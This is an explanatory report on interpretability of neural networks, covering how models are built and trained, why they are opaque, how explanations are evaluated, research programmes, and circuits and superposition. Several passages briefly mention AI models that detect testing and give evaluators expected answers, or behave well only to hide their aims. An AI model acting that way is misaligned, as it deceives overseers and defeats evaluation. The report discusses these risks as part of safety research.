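# Interpretability of Neural Networks: Whether We Can See Inside the Black Box, and Why It Matters to Know How a Model Was Trained

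## What a neural network is and why it is called a black box

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers with an automatic procedure called training, not by hand. Training adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. Neural networks sort medical images, score loan applications, steer cars and generate the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life and says that the models' inner workings "remain poorly understood". Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain what trained networks compute and why.

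### Neurons, weights and activations

The basic part is the neuron. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, define it as a single unit that takes in inputs from several other units and outputs one number. Take a toy neuron in a program that scores loan applications. It has three inputs: the applicant's income, 4 (in tens of thousands of pounds), the applicant's existing debt, 1 (in the same units), and the years in the current job, 2. For each input the neuron has a weight, the number by which it multiplies that input: 2 for income, −3 for debt and 1 for years. The weighted sum is

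(2 × 4) + (−3 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 7.

The neuron also has a threshold, here 5. It outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds the threshold, in this case 2, or 0 if the sum is below the threshold. A second applicant with the same income and job but a debt of 2 produces a sum of 4, so the output is 0.

The weights are the same for both applicants and stay fixed while the program is in use. The output varies by applicant, and researchers call it the neuron's activation on that input. The simple rule used here sets the output to zero when the weighted sum falls short of the threshold, but other rules are also in use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that newer models such as Llama 3 use "gated" neurons instead. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to one of them, and multiplies the results.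 Its activation can be strongly negative as well as positive.

Training sets the weights. Suppose past records show that the right output for the first applicant was 3, but the neuron gave 2. The training procedure calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the output. This effect is proportional to the weight's input, which is 4 for income, 1 for debt and 2 for years. The procedure then adjusts the weights in the same proportion to bring the output closer to 3, say to 2.08, −2.98 and 1.04. The sum is now 7.42 and the output 2.42. Real training adjusts the threshold as well. The procedure repeats this step for example after example. Nobody decides how heavily debt should count, because that weight results from the adjustments made for each example.

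A network is many such neurons in layers. The bottom layer takes in data, such as the pixels of a photograph. Each later layer takes in the activations of the layer below it, and the top layer gives the result. The training procedure traces the error backwards from the top through every layer, then slightly adjusts all the weights at once.

### The transformer and its residual stream

Nearly all current chatbots use a particular arrangement of layers, the transformer, which dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a starting list of numbers. The layers then work on these lists in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, call the running list for each token the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream, computes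 something, and adds the result back in. Nothing leaves the stream unless a later layer adds the negative of what is there. After the last layer the list for a token is therefore a plain sum:

final list = starting list + *a*₁ + *m*₁ + *a*₂ + *m*₂ + … + *a*ₙ + *m*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of layers, *a* is what a layer's attention heads add, and *m* is what its neurons add. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, they can carry information about a person's name to a later "she". The neurons work on each token's list separately. The model turns the final list for the latest token into a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

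Because the layers' contributions are added together, researchers can split a result into the parts that different layers supplied, and much of the work described later in this report relies on this. The parts are not independent, because what a layer adds depends on what earlier layers have already put into the stream. The stream is also small for the amount of information it carries. Elhage and colleagues give its length as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and each layer typically has four times as many neurons. Networks may fit more into the stream by letting the representations of different things overlap, a hypothesis known as superposition.

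### How developers make a language model

Most companies keep their training recipes private. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full recipe for a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The models come in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which are the weights and the few other numbers that training adjusts.

To assemble the data, the team started with 252.6 billion web documents. It filtered out spam, adult sites, non-English text, and documents that were too short, too long or full of symbols, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each document for quality. The team had trained this classifier on chosen examples of good text, including collections of chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, so "quality" here means similarity to those examples.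 To set the proportions of different topics, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and calculated which mixture would do best on a set of tests. The best mixture contained far more science and software text than the web does. The final mix came to about 5.9 trillion tokens, with 76% from web pages, 14% from academic documents and 7% from code.

In pretraining, the network goes through this text and predicts each next token. The correct answer is the token that follows in the text, so nobody has to label the text. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers, much of it generated by other models, and a stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and does not reliably behave like an assistant.

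Post-training changes that, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations and becomes more likely to give answers like the ones in them. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked better than the other, and the better one becomes more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a mathematics problem, the check may simply compare the model's answer with the known solution.

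These stages differ enormously in size. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that OLMo 2, the previous generation, used 22.4 terabytes of text for pretraining, compared with 939,000 fine-tuning examples, 378,000 preference samples and 29,900 samples for reinforcement learning. The institute enlarged the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments follow the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 150,000 preference pairs and 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, about 302,000 of which come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. Pretraining also takes the most time. The first 32-billion-parameter reasoning version took roughly 56 days to train on up to 1,024 specialised chips, with about 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. The small stages still matter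 a great deal, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains in capability have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation during use.

Training stages have no standard order. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares open models stage by stage, OLMo 2 went from fine-tuning to preference tuning to reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, an open model from Switzerland, had reinforcement learning before preference tuning and a further alignment stage at the end. One variant of Olmo 3 skips the example conversations and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

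People choose the sources, the filters, the arrangement of layers, the tests that decide the mixture, the example answers and the rule that assigns rewards. Some of these choices take effect indirectly, as when a classifier applies a standard of quality to billions of documents that no one will read. But as Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". No one chooses what a given weight should be or what a given neuron should respond to.

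### A box made of glass

A commercial chatbot is a sealed "black box" to its customers, who see only the text that goes in and comes out because the company keeps the weights private. The company itself, and anyone who downloads a model with published weights, can print every weight, record every activation on any input, and change any of these numbers to see what happens to the output. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a living brain.

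For this reason, Thomas Fel, who studies the networks that process images, prefers to call a neural network a "glass box." In an interview at Harvard's Kempner Institute for *A Beautiful Puzzle* (Lang, 2026), he said, "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet."

The numbers inside a network have no labels. The toy neuron above was easy to read because its inputs had names. A neuron twenty layers up multiplies thousands of unnamed numbers by thousands of weights, and its output is one more unnamed number for later layers to use. Davide Castelvecchi adds in *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (Scientific American, 2016) that a network spreads what it has learned over many connections, whereas a conventional database would store each item in a definite place. In the residual stream, the positions in the list of numbers need not mean anything, even in principle. Elhage and colleagues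 point out that if one rotated the whole stream and adjusted the weights to match, the numbers in it would change but the model would behave exactly as before. Neurons are a better place to look for meaning, because each applies its own cut-off to its own sum.

Elhage and colleagues compare interpreting a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled program, the machine instructions a computer produces from a programmer's readable code. The comparison is useful but understates the difficulty, because a trained network, unlike a compiled program, was never translated from code that a person wrote with named variables and a purpose for each part.

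Scale makes the problem worse. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, is small by present standards but has 307,200 neurons, in 48 layers of 6,400. Studying each neuron for one minute would take 5,120 hours, about two and a half working years, and would still not explain how the neurons work together. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used a later model, GPT-4, to write and score a short explanation of every one of these neurons. Most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, meaning that by GPT-4's own scoring they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activations.

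### Three questions in the word "understand"

People who want to understand a network may want to know different things. Some want to know what the network computes, meaning which properties of the input it uses and how it combines them. Some want to know why training produced that computation rather than another. Others mainly want to know what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried.

An engineer can trace how a network reached a decision without learning why it was trained to decide that way. Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, told Scientific American that in many countries a bank must by law explain why it turned down a loan applicant, and that a bank using a deep network might not be able to. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan to a baker, and an engineer traces the calculation and finds that the baker's postcode lowered the score by enough to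 tip the decision. The trace shows what the network computed, but not why the postcode counts. Perhaps a factory closed in the baker's district and many borrowers there defaulted. Or perhaps the "right answers" in the training records were the decisions of loan officers who avoided the district for years. Either history could produce the same weights, but the baker would have a very different complaint in the second case.

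The training records do not settle the matter either. An auditor who finds the wave of defaults has learned something about the network's origins, but the network may rely on the employer's name or the age of the bank account instead of the postcode, since these are correlated in the data. The auditor would have to examine the computation or run careful tests to find out which it uses.

The bank may have good grounds for some predictions about the network even if it knows neither what the network calculates nor where that calculation came from. If the network was right about 95 of every 100 past applicants in a fair test, it will probably do about as well on new applicants who resemble them. The test is much weaker evidence for a kind of applicant it didn't include, such as one with income in a foreign currency. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical outputs can compute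 them in radically different ways, one using properties that hold up in new conditions and the other using a shortcut that fails there. A test can't distinguish the two models unless it includes an input for which their outputs differ. Anyone who has the weights can run the network to find out what it does with a particular application, but it is harder to predict what it will do with a whole class of applications that no one has filled in yet.

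Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem in 1991, when he was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University teaching a small network to steer a military Humvee from camera images. The network learned by copying his driving for a few minutes at a time. It drove well until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. Back in the laboratory, he fed the network many different images, compared its responses, and discovered that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road. He learned this without decoding the network's weights. The network probably came to rely on grass because grass would have lined the road where he trained it. To foresee the swerve, he would have needed to know both that the network relied on grass and that the route ahead included a place without any.

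## What interpretability researchers are trying to achieve

Pomerleau looked for the cause of the swerve in order to fix it, which is called debugging. Other people have other reasons for understanding a network. A regulator may want to know whether a bank's model treats applicants of different races differently. The baker whom the bank refused wants grounds for an appeal. A doctor wants to know when to overrule a diagnostic program. Scientists may hope to learn from a model that outperforms them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) cites a study of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, in which researchers found chess concepts that were new to grandmasters and that the grandmasters could learn. Many researchers who study chatbots want to find dangerous behaviour in a model before a company releases it.

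These aims require different evidence. The baker needs an explanation of a single decision and some hint of what would have changed it. The regulator needs a pattern across thousands of decisions. Someone checking a chatbot for dangerous behaviour needs to know how it will respond to requests no one has typed yet.

### One word for several aims

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models and found them varied and sometimes conflicting. Many papers declared a model interpretable without saying in what sense. Engineers normally grade a model by comparing its predictions with the right answers, and Lipton argued that anyone who also asks for an interpretation must care about something this score leaves out. An employer, for instance, wants a hiring program to be lawful and ethical as well as good at picking productive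 staff, and nobody knows how to write ethics as a formula. Lipton advised researchers to identify what the score leaves out in each case.

Trust is the most common answer, and he finds several meanings in it. If trust means confidence that the model will be accurate, a good accuracy test is enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means comfort, an explanation may reassure people without improving the model. It may also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Society loses little by handing control to a model that fails only where people also fail, but a model that fails on cases people find easy needs supervision, even if its overall accuracy is the same. Police might trust a crime forecast to be accurate and still not trust it to account for racial bias in the records, or for the effect of its own forecasts on where officers go and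 whom they arrest.

A model can also be accurate for reasons that stop holding once people use it. Lipton describes a model from work by Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive. More records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, but a doctor who saw that the model associated asthma with lower risk would have been suspicious.

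Some of the aims conflict. FICO, whose scores American lenders use, has said publicly that it builds its credit models with a simple weighted-sum method partly because people can interpret the result. Applicants who know what counts can challenge an error. But they can also ask for a higher credit limit and spend no more than before, which improves their ratio of debt to available credit without making repayment more likely. The more people do this, the less accurately the score predicts who will repay. European law nevertheless favors the applicant. The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and requires safeguards such as human intervention, and its AI Act includes a right to an explanation of individual decisions by high-risk systems.

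### Seeing how a model works and explaining what it did

Lipton divides the methods into two groups. Some offer transparency, an understanding of how the model works, which he describes at three levels. For the whole model, a person would be able to work through the full calculation from the input and the weights in a reasonable time. For the parts, each one would have a plain meaning, as "income" and "debt" did in the toy neuron. For the training procedure, mathematicians would understand it well enough to prove that it settles on a single solution. Today's chatbots are not transparent at any of these levels.

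Simple kinds of model are not automatically interpretable. A weighted sum with 50,000 inputs is too long for anyone to follow, and a small neural network may be easier. Weights can also mislead, even when the inputs have plain labels. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Without those inputs, vaccination can serve as a sign of frailty, since frail people are more likely to get the vaccine, and its weight can then make vaccination appear to raise the risk.

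The other group is explanations after the fact, or *post hoc* explanations, which give information about a result without necessarily showing how the model reached it. Examples are a heat map over the parts of a photograph that affected the result, a written justification, and a set of past tumours that resemble the new one. People mostly explain themselves in this way, and their explanations may have little to do with how they decide. This approach lets engineers keep an accurate but opaque model and add the explanation later, but the explanation may not come from the process that produced the decision. In one system Lipton describes, a model played a game while a second model, trained on human players' explanations, put the first model's strategy into words. That training rewards wording that a human player might have used, whether or not it fits what the first model computed. Cynthia Rudin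 concluded in 2019 that researchers should give up on after-the-fact explanations and build models that people can follow from the start.

In recent work on chatbots, researchers start with a trained model that nobody can read and try to recover something like Lipton's second level of transparency, in which each part has a plain meaning. This work does not fit neatly into either group.

### How to test an explanation

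Researchers who disagree about what an explanation is for will also disagree about whether it is any good. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) tried to make these judgements more systematic. Their account of why people need interpretability resembles Lipton's. As *Explaining Explanations* (2018) summarises it, the need arises when the problem statement is incomplete, so that the training procedure optimises something other than what people want. Doshi-Velez and Kim then set out three levels of evaluation.

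The most demanding level is a test on the real task with the people who do it. In an example from *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), doctors make diagnoses with the help of a diagnostic system, and researchers compare their results with a reasonable baseline. *Explain To Decide* (2023) adds that a natural standard for such tests is how much explanations written by humans would help other humans with the same task.

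Experts are expensive and scarce, so the next level uses a simplified task that needs no expertise. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (a test called forward simulation), or say what change to the input would have produced a different output.

The least demanding level involves no people. Researchers pick a formal quantity to stand in for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a model, and measure that. This suits early work, but the result is only as good as the stand-in, and Lipton's examples show that a stand-in such as "the model is a weighted sum" can easily fail.

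OpenAI's project to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL scored its explanations by forward simulation, with GPT-4 in place of human participants. GPT-4 read each explanation and predicted when the neuron would be active, and the team compared these predictions with the real activations. Volunteers could not have done this for so many neurons. But a high score shows only that GPT-4 could use the explanation to predict activations, not that a person could, or that anyone would make a better decision as a result. Orgad and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not reliably improve people's performance. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that the test match the claim, so a researcher who claims that an explanation helps doctors has to test it with doctors.

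### How separate communities came to share a name

The earliest researchers wanted to know what a network could learn and in what form, and were not concerned with loans or safety. Barez and colleagues trace this work to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked out in 1969 which functions certain simple networks could not represent. Their results helped put neural network research out of favour for a time. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network could learn to spread a concept over several neurons, some of which had a recognisable meaning. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman fed sentences to a small network and plotted how its internal state changed from word to word.

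Once neural networks became useful, researchers in several fields began to study how they worked inside, mostly without much contact with one another. In computer vision, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of an image network detected edges and the deeper ones detected more complex patterns. Language researchers found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Between 2016 and 2019 they turned to probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict one property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a layer's activations. Probes found many such properties, but a network does not necessarily use everything a probe can find. Meanwhile, researchers in explainable AI developed methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a decision, which is closer to what a doctor or a loan applicant might ask for.

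The term "mechanistic interpretability" spread from work on image models. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues started the Circuits programme on the premise that networks consist of meaningful features joined by understandable algorithms. Others extended this work to language models, and many new researchers joined them because they wanted to make AI safe. Barez and colleagues now count much of the earlier work, going back to Hinton, as part of the same history.

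In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) find four uses of the word "mechanistic" in interpretability research. The strictest requires a finding to include a claim about cause and effect, while a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use the word for a particular movement and its culture, and others for the entire field of interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this confusion to a split between the older community in language processing and a newer one that developed alongside it. Readers of a "mechanistic" result therefore have to check whether the researchers changed something inside the model and saw the output change, or only observed a correlation.

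### A discipline without agreed standards

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) notes that researchers still share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Many instead assume that activations hold the variables of a computation, that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together amount to algorithms a person could understand to some degree. All three assumptions could be false, or only partly true, for some networks. Without a shared definition, two teams can disagree about whether anyone has explained a given circuit and have no test to settle it.

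In the same paper, Simon and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement of experiments than on mathematical laws. They think this is natural, because properties that are meaningful to people are hard to express mathematically. Their example is the difficulty of writing a formula that tells dogs from cats using the brightness of each pixel. Contrasting interpretability with mathematical theory helps their case for "learning mechanics", the mathematical theory of training they are promoting. But they concede that such a theory would be too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself, and they compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. Biologists learned a great deal before they had many equations. A greater weakness of interpretability than its lack of equations is that a researcher's sense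 that a pattern "makes sense" often decides whether it counts as a finding.

Peer review provides less of a check on that judgement than in most sciences. Barez and colleagues' map of the field distinguishes formally published work from work that has not passed peer review. Several influential papers have not, including Anthropic's account of the residual stream and OpenAI's neuron explanations, which the companies published on their own websites. Simon and colleagues describe the field as closely tied to Anthropic, to the AI safety community and to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, though university groups increasingly work on it too. The companies also have better access to models, because most methods, as Orgad and colleagues point out, need the weights and activations that these companies usually keep private. A university group can repeat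 an experiment on an open model, but often cannot check what a company's staff found inside a commercial one.

Orgad and colleagues also compare interpretability with the rest of machine learning, where a new method has to beat older ones on a shared test. Interpretability has few such tests, and researchers often compare their methods only with one another. Some comparisons with simpler techniques have been disappointing. On one benchmark, AxBench, written instructions or further training often controlled a language model better than interpretability methods did.

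They propose judging a finding by what it lets people do. They call work actionable if it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They grade work separately on how precisely it specifies the action and how well the researchers have tested it. By this standard, the field still needs to improve. In 2025, 21.8% of the papers submitted to a workshop on this theme were marked insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. One reviewer's complaint was enough to count a paper, but these papers were submitted to a workshop on practical use, so the share in the field at large may well be higher.

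David Bau, a researcher at Northeastern University, has defended curiosity as a guide, arguing that no one can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. One of the examples in Orgad and colleagues supports him. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues described the neuron layers of a transformer as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the text calls up stored content. They proposed no particular use, and Orgad and colleagues place the work at the bottom of both scales. The next year other researchers used the idea to edit individual facts in a model, which puts their work at the top of both. A funder who had applied the scales strictly in 2021 might have turned down the study that made the editing possible. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is necessary and don't ask every paper to have an immediate use. Their stronger argument is that using a finding tests whether it is true.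 If a component stores a fact, changing that component should change the fact and little else. Even then, the edit may succeed for a reason other than the stated one.

### Six research programmes

Barez and colleagues sort current work into six orientations (research programmes with different goals) and rate each one using their own judgement rather than measurement.

| Orientation | What researchers try to do | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
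|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Work on test problems that resemble the safety problems of future models, with any method that helps | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Reverse-engineer the complete computation | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain mathematically how structure forms during training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict from the training process how a model will turn out, and intervene before faults form | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
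| Introspective | Train models to report on their own workings | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Use software, including other language models, to find and describe internal parts | Short | Medium | Low |

The programmes overlap. A team that uses a simple probe during training as an early warning is working both pragmatically and across time. Some programmes also compete for money and staff, especially the pragmatic and ambitious ones, because supporters of the ambitious programme hold that only a full account of a model can rule out a hidden fault. The "high" in the ambitious programme's row describes how hard it would be for a model to deceive someone who had a complete account of it, if the programme succeeded in producing one. Barez and colleagues say that results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings.

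Fairness and the right to contest a decision hardly appear in the table, partly because the survey is about AI safety and partly because newer research has moved away from the loan applicant. Researchers still pursue those aims mainly in explainable AI, where some work out what a person would have to change, such as income, to get a different answer. Of the six orientations, the introspective one comes closest to the needs of ordinary users, since anyone can ask a chatbot a follow-up question without access to its weights, but it gives some of the weakest evidence. Language models learn from text in which people give reasons, so they can produce a convincing reason that has no connection with the computation behind the answer. Barez and colleagues recommend treating such reports as hypotheses to check by other means, and reject them as proof that a model has no hidden goal.

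### A target for 2027

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a date for the safety aim. He wants the company to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027, according to Gülen (2025) in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*. Amodei argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can stop the progress of AI, but that people can still influence the order in which they build things and how they introduce them. He wants better interpretability before AI becomes much more powerful, and Gülen quotes him as "very concerned" about using such systems without a better grasp of how they work.

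It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met this goal, because measuring "most" requires knowing how many problems a model has, including those nobody has found. Researchers can instead plant known flaws in a model and count how many an auditor detects, but the resulting score applies to natural flaws only if the planted ones resemble them. The goal also doesn't define what counts as a problem. A method that finds nine in ten harmless quirks but misses the one dangerous tendency would meet the goal as worded.

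Other warnings have followed as models have improved. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that the developers of such models do not know exactly how the models think. It quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Those consequences depend on users, rivals and governments as well as on the inside of the model, so his remark is little evidence about the state of interpretability. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West made a more specific case in *Science* the same year. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Such a model could give the answers its evaluators expect, and the evaluators would then learn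 little about its behaviour elsewhere. Horvitz and West want developers to add tests that look more like real use.

Many researchers think our understanding of AI models lags behind the models' capability, and Barez and colleagues call the difference the "interpretability gap". Nobody has measured this gap. Researchers can compare capability scores across models, but they have no agreed unit for understanding, so they can't say precisely whether the gap grew or shrank last year. Horvitz and West also worry that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, people may "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI" and stop questioning its decisions, which better methods would not fix.

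## The view that a network can be taken apart and read in full

Supporters of the ambitious programme in interpretability think researchers can divide a trained network into parts with plain meanings, trace how the parts combine, and so explain everything the network computes. Nobody has done this for a chatbot, but the attempt has produced tools that researchers with narrower aims also use.

### Features, circuits and universality

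In the OpenAI essay *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared their field to biology when the microscope was new. They spent thousands of hours studying single neurons and weights, mainly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, whereas most earlier work had looked for a simple explanation of a whole network. They made three claims. The first is that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input that correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, and a single neuron is the simplest case. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, from which a person can read a meaningful algorithm. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called all three claims speculative and noted that one of Theodor Schwann's three claims about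 cells, made in 1839, turned out to be badly wrong.

Their best evidence concerns neurons that respond to curves, each at its own angle. When a computer adjusts an image until one of these neurons responds as strongly as possible, the image fills with curves. Photographs that strongly activate the neuron contain curves at the expected angle. Artificial drawings of curves activate it too, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. When the researchers rotate a photograph, the neuron's activation fades and the neuron for the next angle activates instead.

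The other tests used the weights. At each point along the curve, earlier and cruder curve detectors have positive weights if their angle matches the curve's and negative weights if it is opposite. Neurons in the next layer use the result to detect circles and spirals. The team also set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following the pattern they had read from the trained one. The handmade circuit behaved much like the original, which would be unlikely if they had misread the pattern.

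Even so, Olah and colleagues could not rule out that something other than a curve occasionally activates these neurons, and they did not know what many of the smaller weights do. These gaps hardly affect the explanation of how the network detects curves, but they make it harder to be sure that the network contains nothing else.

Circuits deeper in the network can be just as orderly. InceptionV1 has one path for dog heads that face left and another for dog heads that face right. Each path suppresses the other, and a later neuron combines them to respond to a head facing either way. A neuron that detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout could also have worked, and the team was surprised that training had produced the tidier solution.

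The researchers had only anecdotal evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors in four image networks but had not compared whole circuits across models. If the claim is false, what researchers learn from one model will not carry over to the next, and they will have to start again with each important release.

### Why supporters want the whole account

An auditor who samples a model's behaviour can find faults but cannot show that none remain. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that a complete list of the model's features would help with this. The claim that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone covers everything inside it, so nobody can check the claim against a list with gaps. With the full list, an auditor could go through the entries one by one without first guessing what might be wrong. For Pomerleau's steering network, the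 list would have included roadside grass before the Humvee reached a bridge. The list would be a large step towards ruling out particular circuits, but it would not be a proof, because harmless features could combine to produce harmful behaviour.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives two further reasons in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by adding lines that print values. Each run gives a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and inspect it, often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao expects the difference to matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model may be behaving well only to hide its aims.

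His second reason is that future systems will probably look very different from today's. If developers suppress a fault without knowing why their method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Understanding the cause would give them a better idea of which changes to the model would bring the fault back.

### Three features in two dimensions

Many neurons respond to more than one feature, so researchers cannot list a network's features by listing its neurons. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits very hard to read, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. A 2026 claim that single neurons are readable after all would, if correct, remove much of this difficulty.

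Olah and colleagues noticed that some of the mixing happens after the network has already detected a feature cleanly. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, perhaps because the network needs fewer neurons if features share them. Since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, later layers can usually distinguish them.

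The superposition hypothesis generalises this observation. A space with *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore store many more features than it has neurons, if it can tolerate some overlap between them.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks really do this. Their networks squeeze a long list of feature values into a shorter list of numbers and then try to recover the original. Three features and two numbers are enough to see how it works. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 in a plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

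arrow 1 = (1, 0), arrow 2 = (−0.5, 0.87), arrow 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

We measure the overlap of two arrows by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. For arrows 1 and 2 this gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other pairs give the same result. The network stores the active features by adding their arrows. To read a feature back, it takes the overlap of the stored sum with that feature's arrow and sets any negative reading to zero, as the simple neuron in the loan program does when its threshold is zero.

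| Active features | Stored numbers | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference with the other two is negative, so the threshold removes it and the network recovers the feature perfectly. When two are active, each comes back at half strength. When all three are active, their arrows cancel and the network recovers none of them.

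Whether the arrangement pays off depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the others and always at strength 1. Two active features produce a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and three produce an error of 3. The average error is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p*³ × 3 = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³.

The network could instead give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and drop feature 3, always guessing its average value, *p*. The average squared error is then *p*(1 − *p*). If each feature is active 5% of the time, this error is about 0.048, twelve times the triangle's 0.004. If each is active half the time, it is 0.25, compared with 0.56 for the triangle. The two errors are equal when *p* is one third.

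The threshold is essential. For a network without one, Elhage and colleagues give a cost that depends only on the arrows *W*. With equally important features it is

Σᵢ (1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)².

The first sum penalises features that the network leaves out, and the second penalises overlap, whether positive or negative. For the triangle, the first sum is 0 and the second is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, because each of the three pairs counts twice. Dropping one feature gives a loss of only 1, the lowest that any set of arrows for three features in a plane can reach. With a threshold, negative overlap adds nothing to the loss when one feature is active at a time, so the triangle's loss falls to zero.

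The trained networks followed this logic. In one experiment, networks had to represent 20 features of decreasing importance using only five numbers. The network without a threshold kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. So did the network with a threshold when features were active all the time. As the features became rarer, the network with a threshold began to store extra ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, starting with the less important features. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other, while features that occurred together tended to lie at right angles.

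Another measure gives the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²,

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is the feature's arrow scaled to length 1 and the sum includes the feature itself. In the triangle this is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so three features share two dimensions equally. When the team trained networks to store up to 400 features in 30 numbers, the shares clustered around a few fractions, including 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5. These correspond to features arranged as tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. Neighbouring features in a pentagon have a positive overlap, which a threshold at zero does not remove, so those networks learned a slightly higher threshold.

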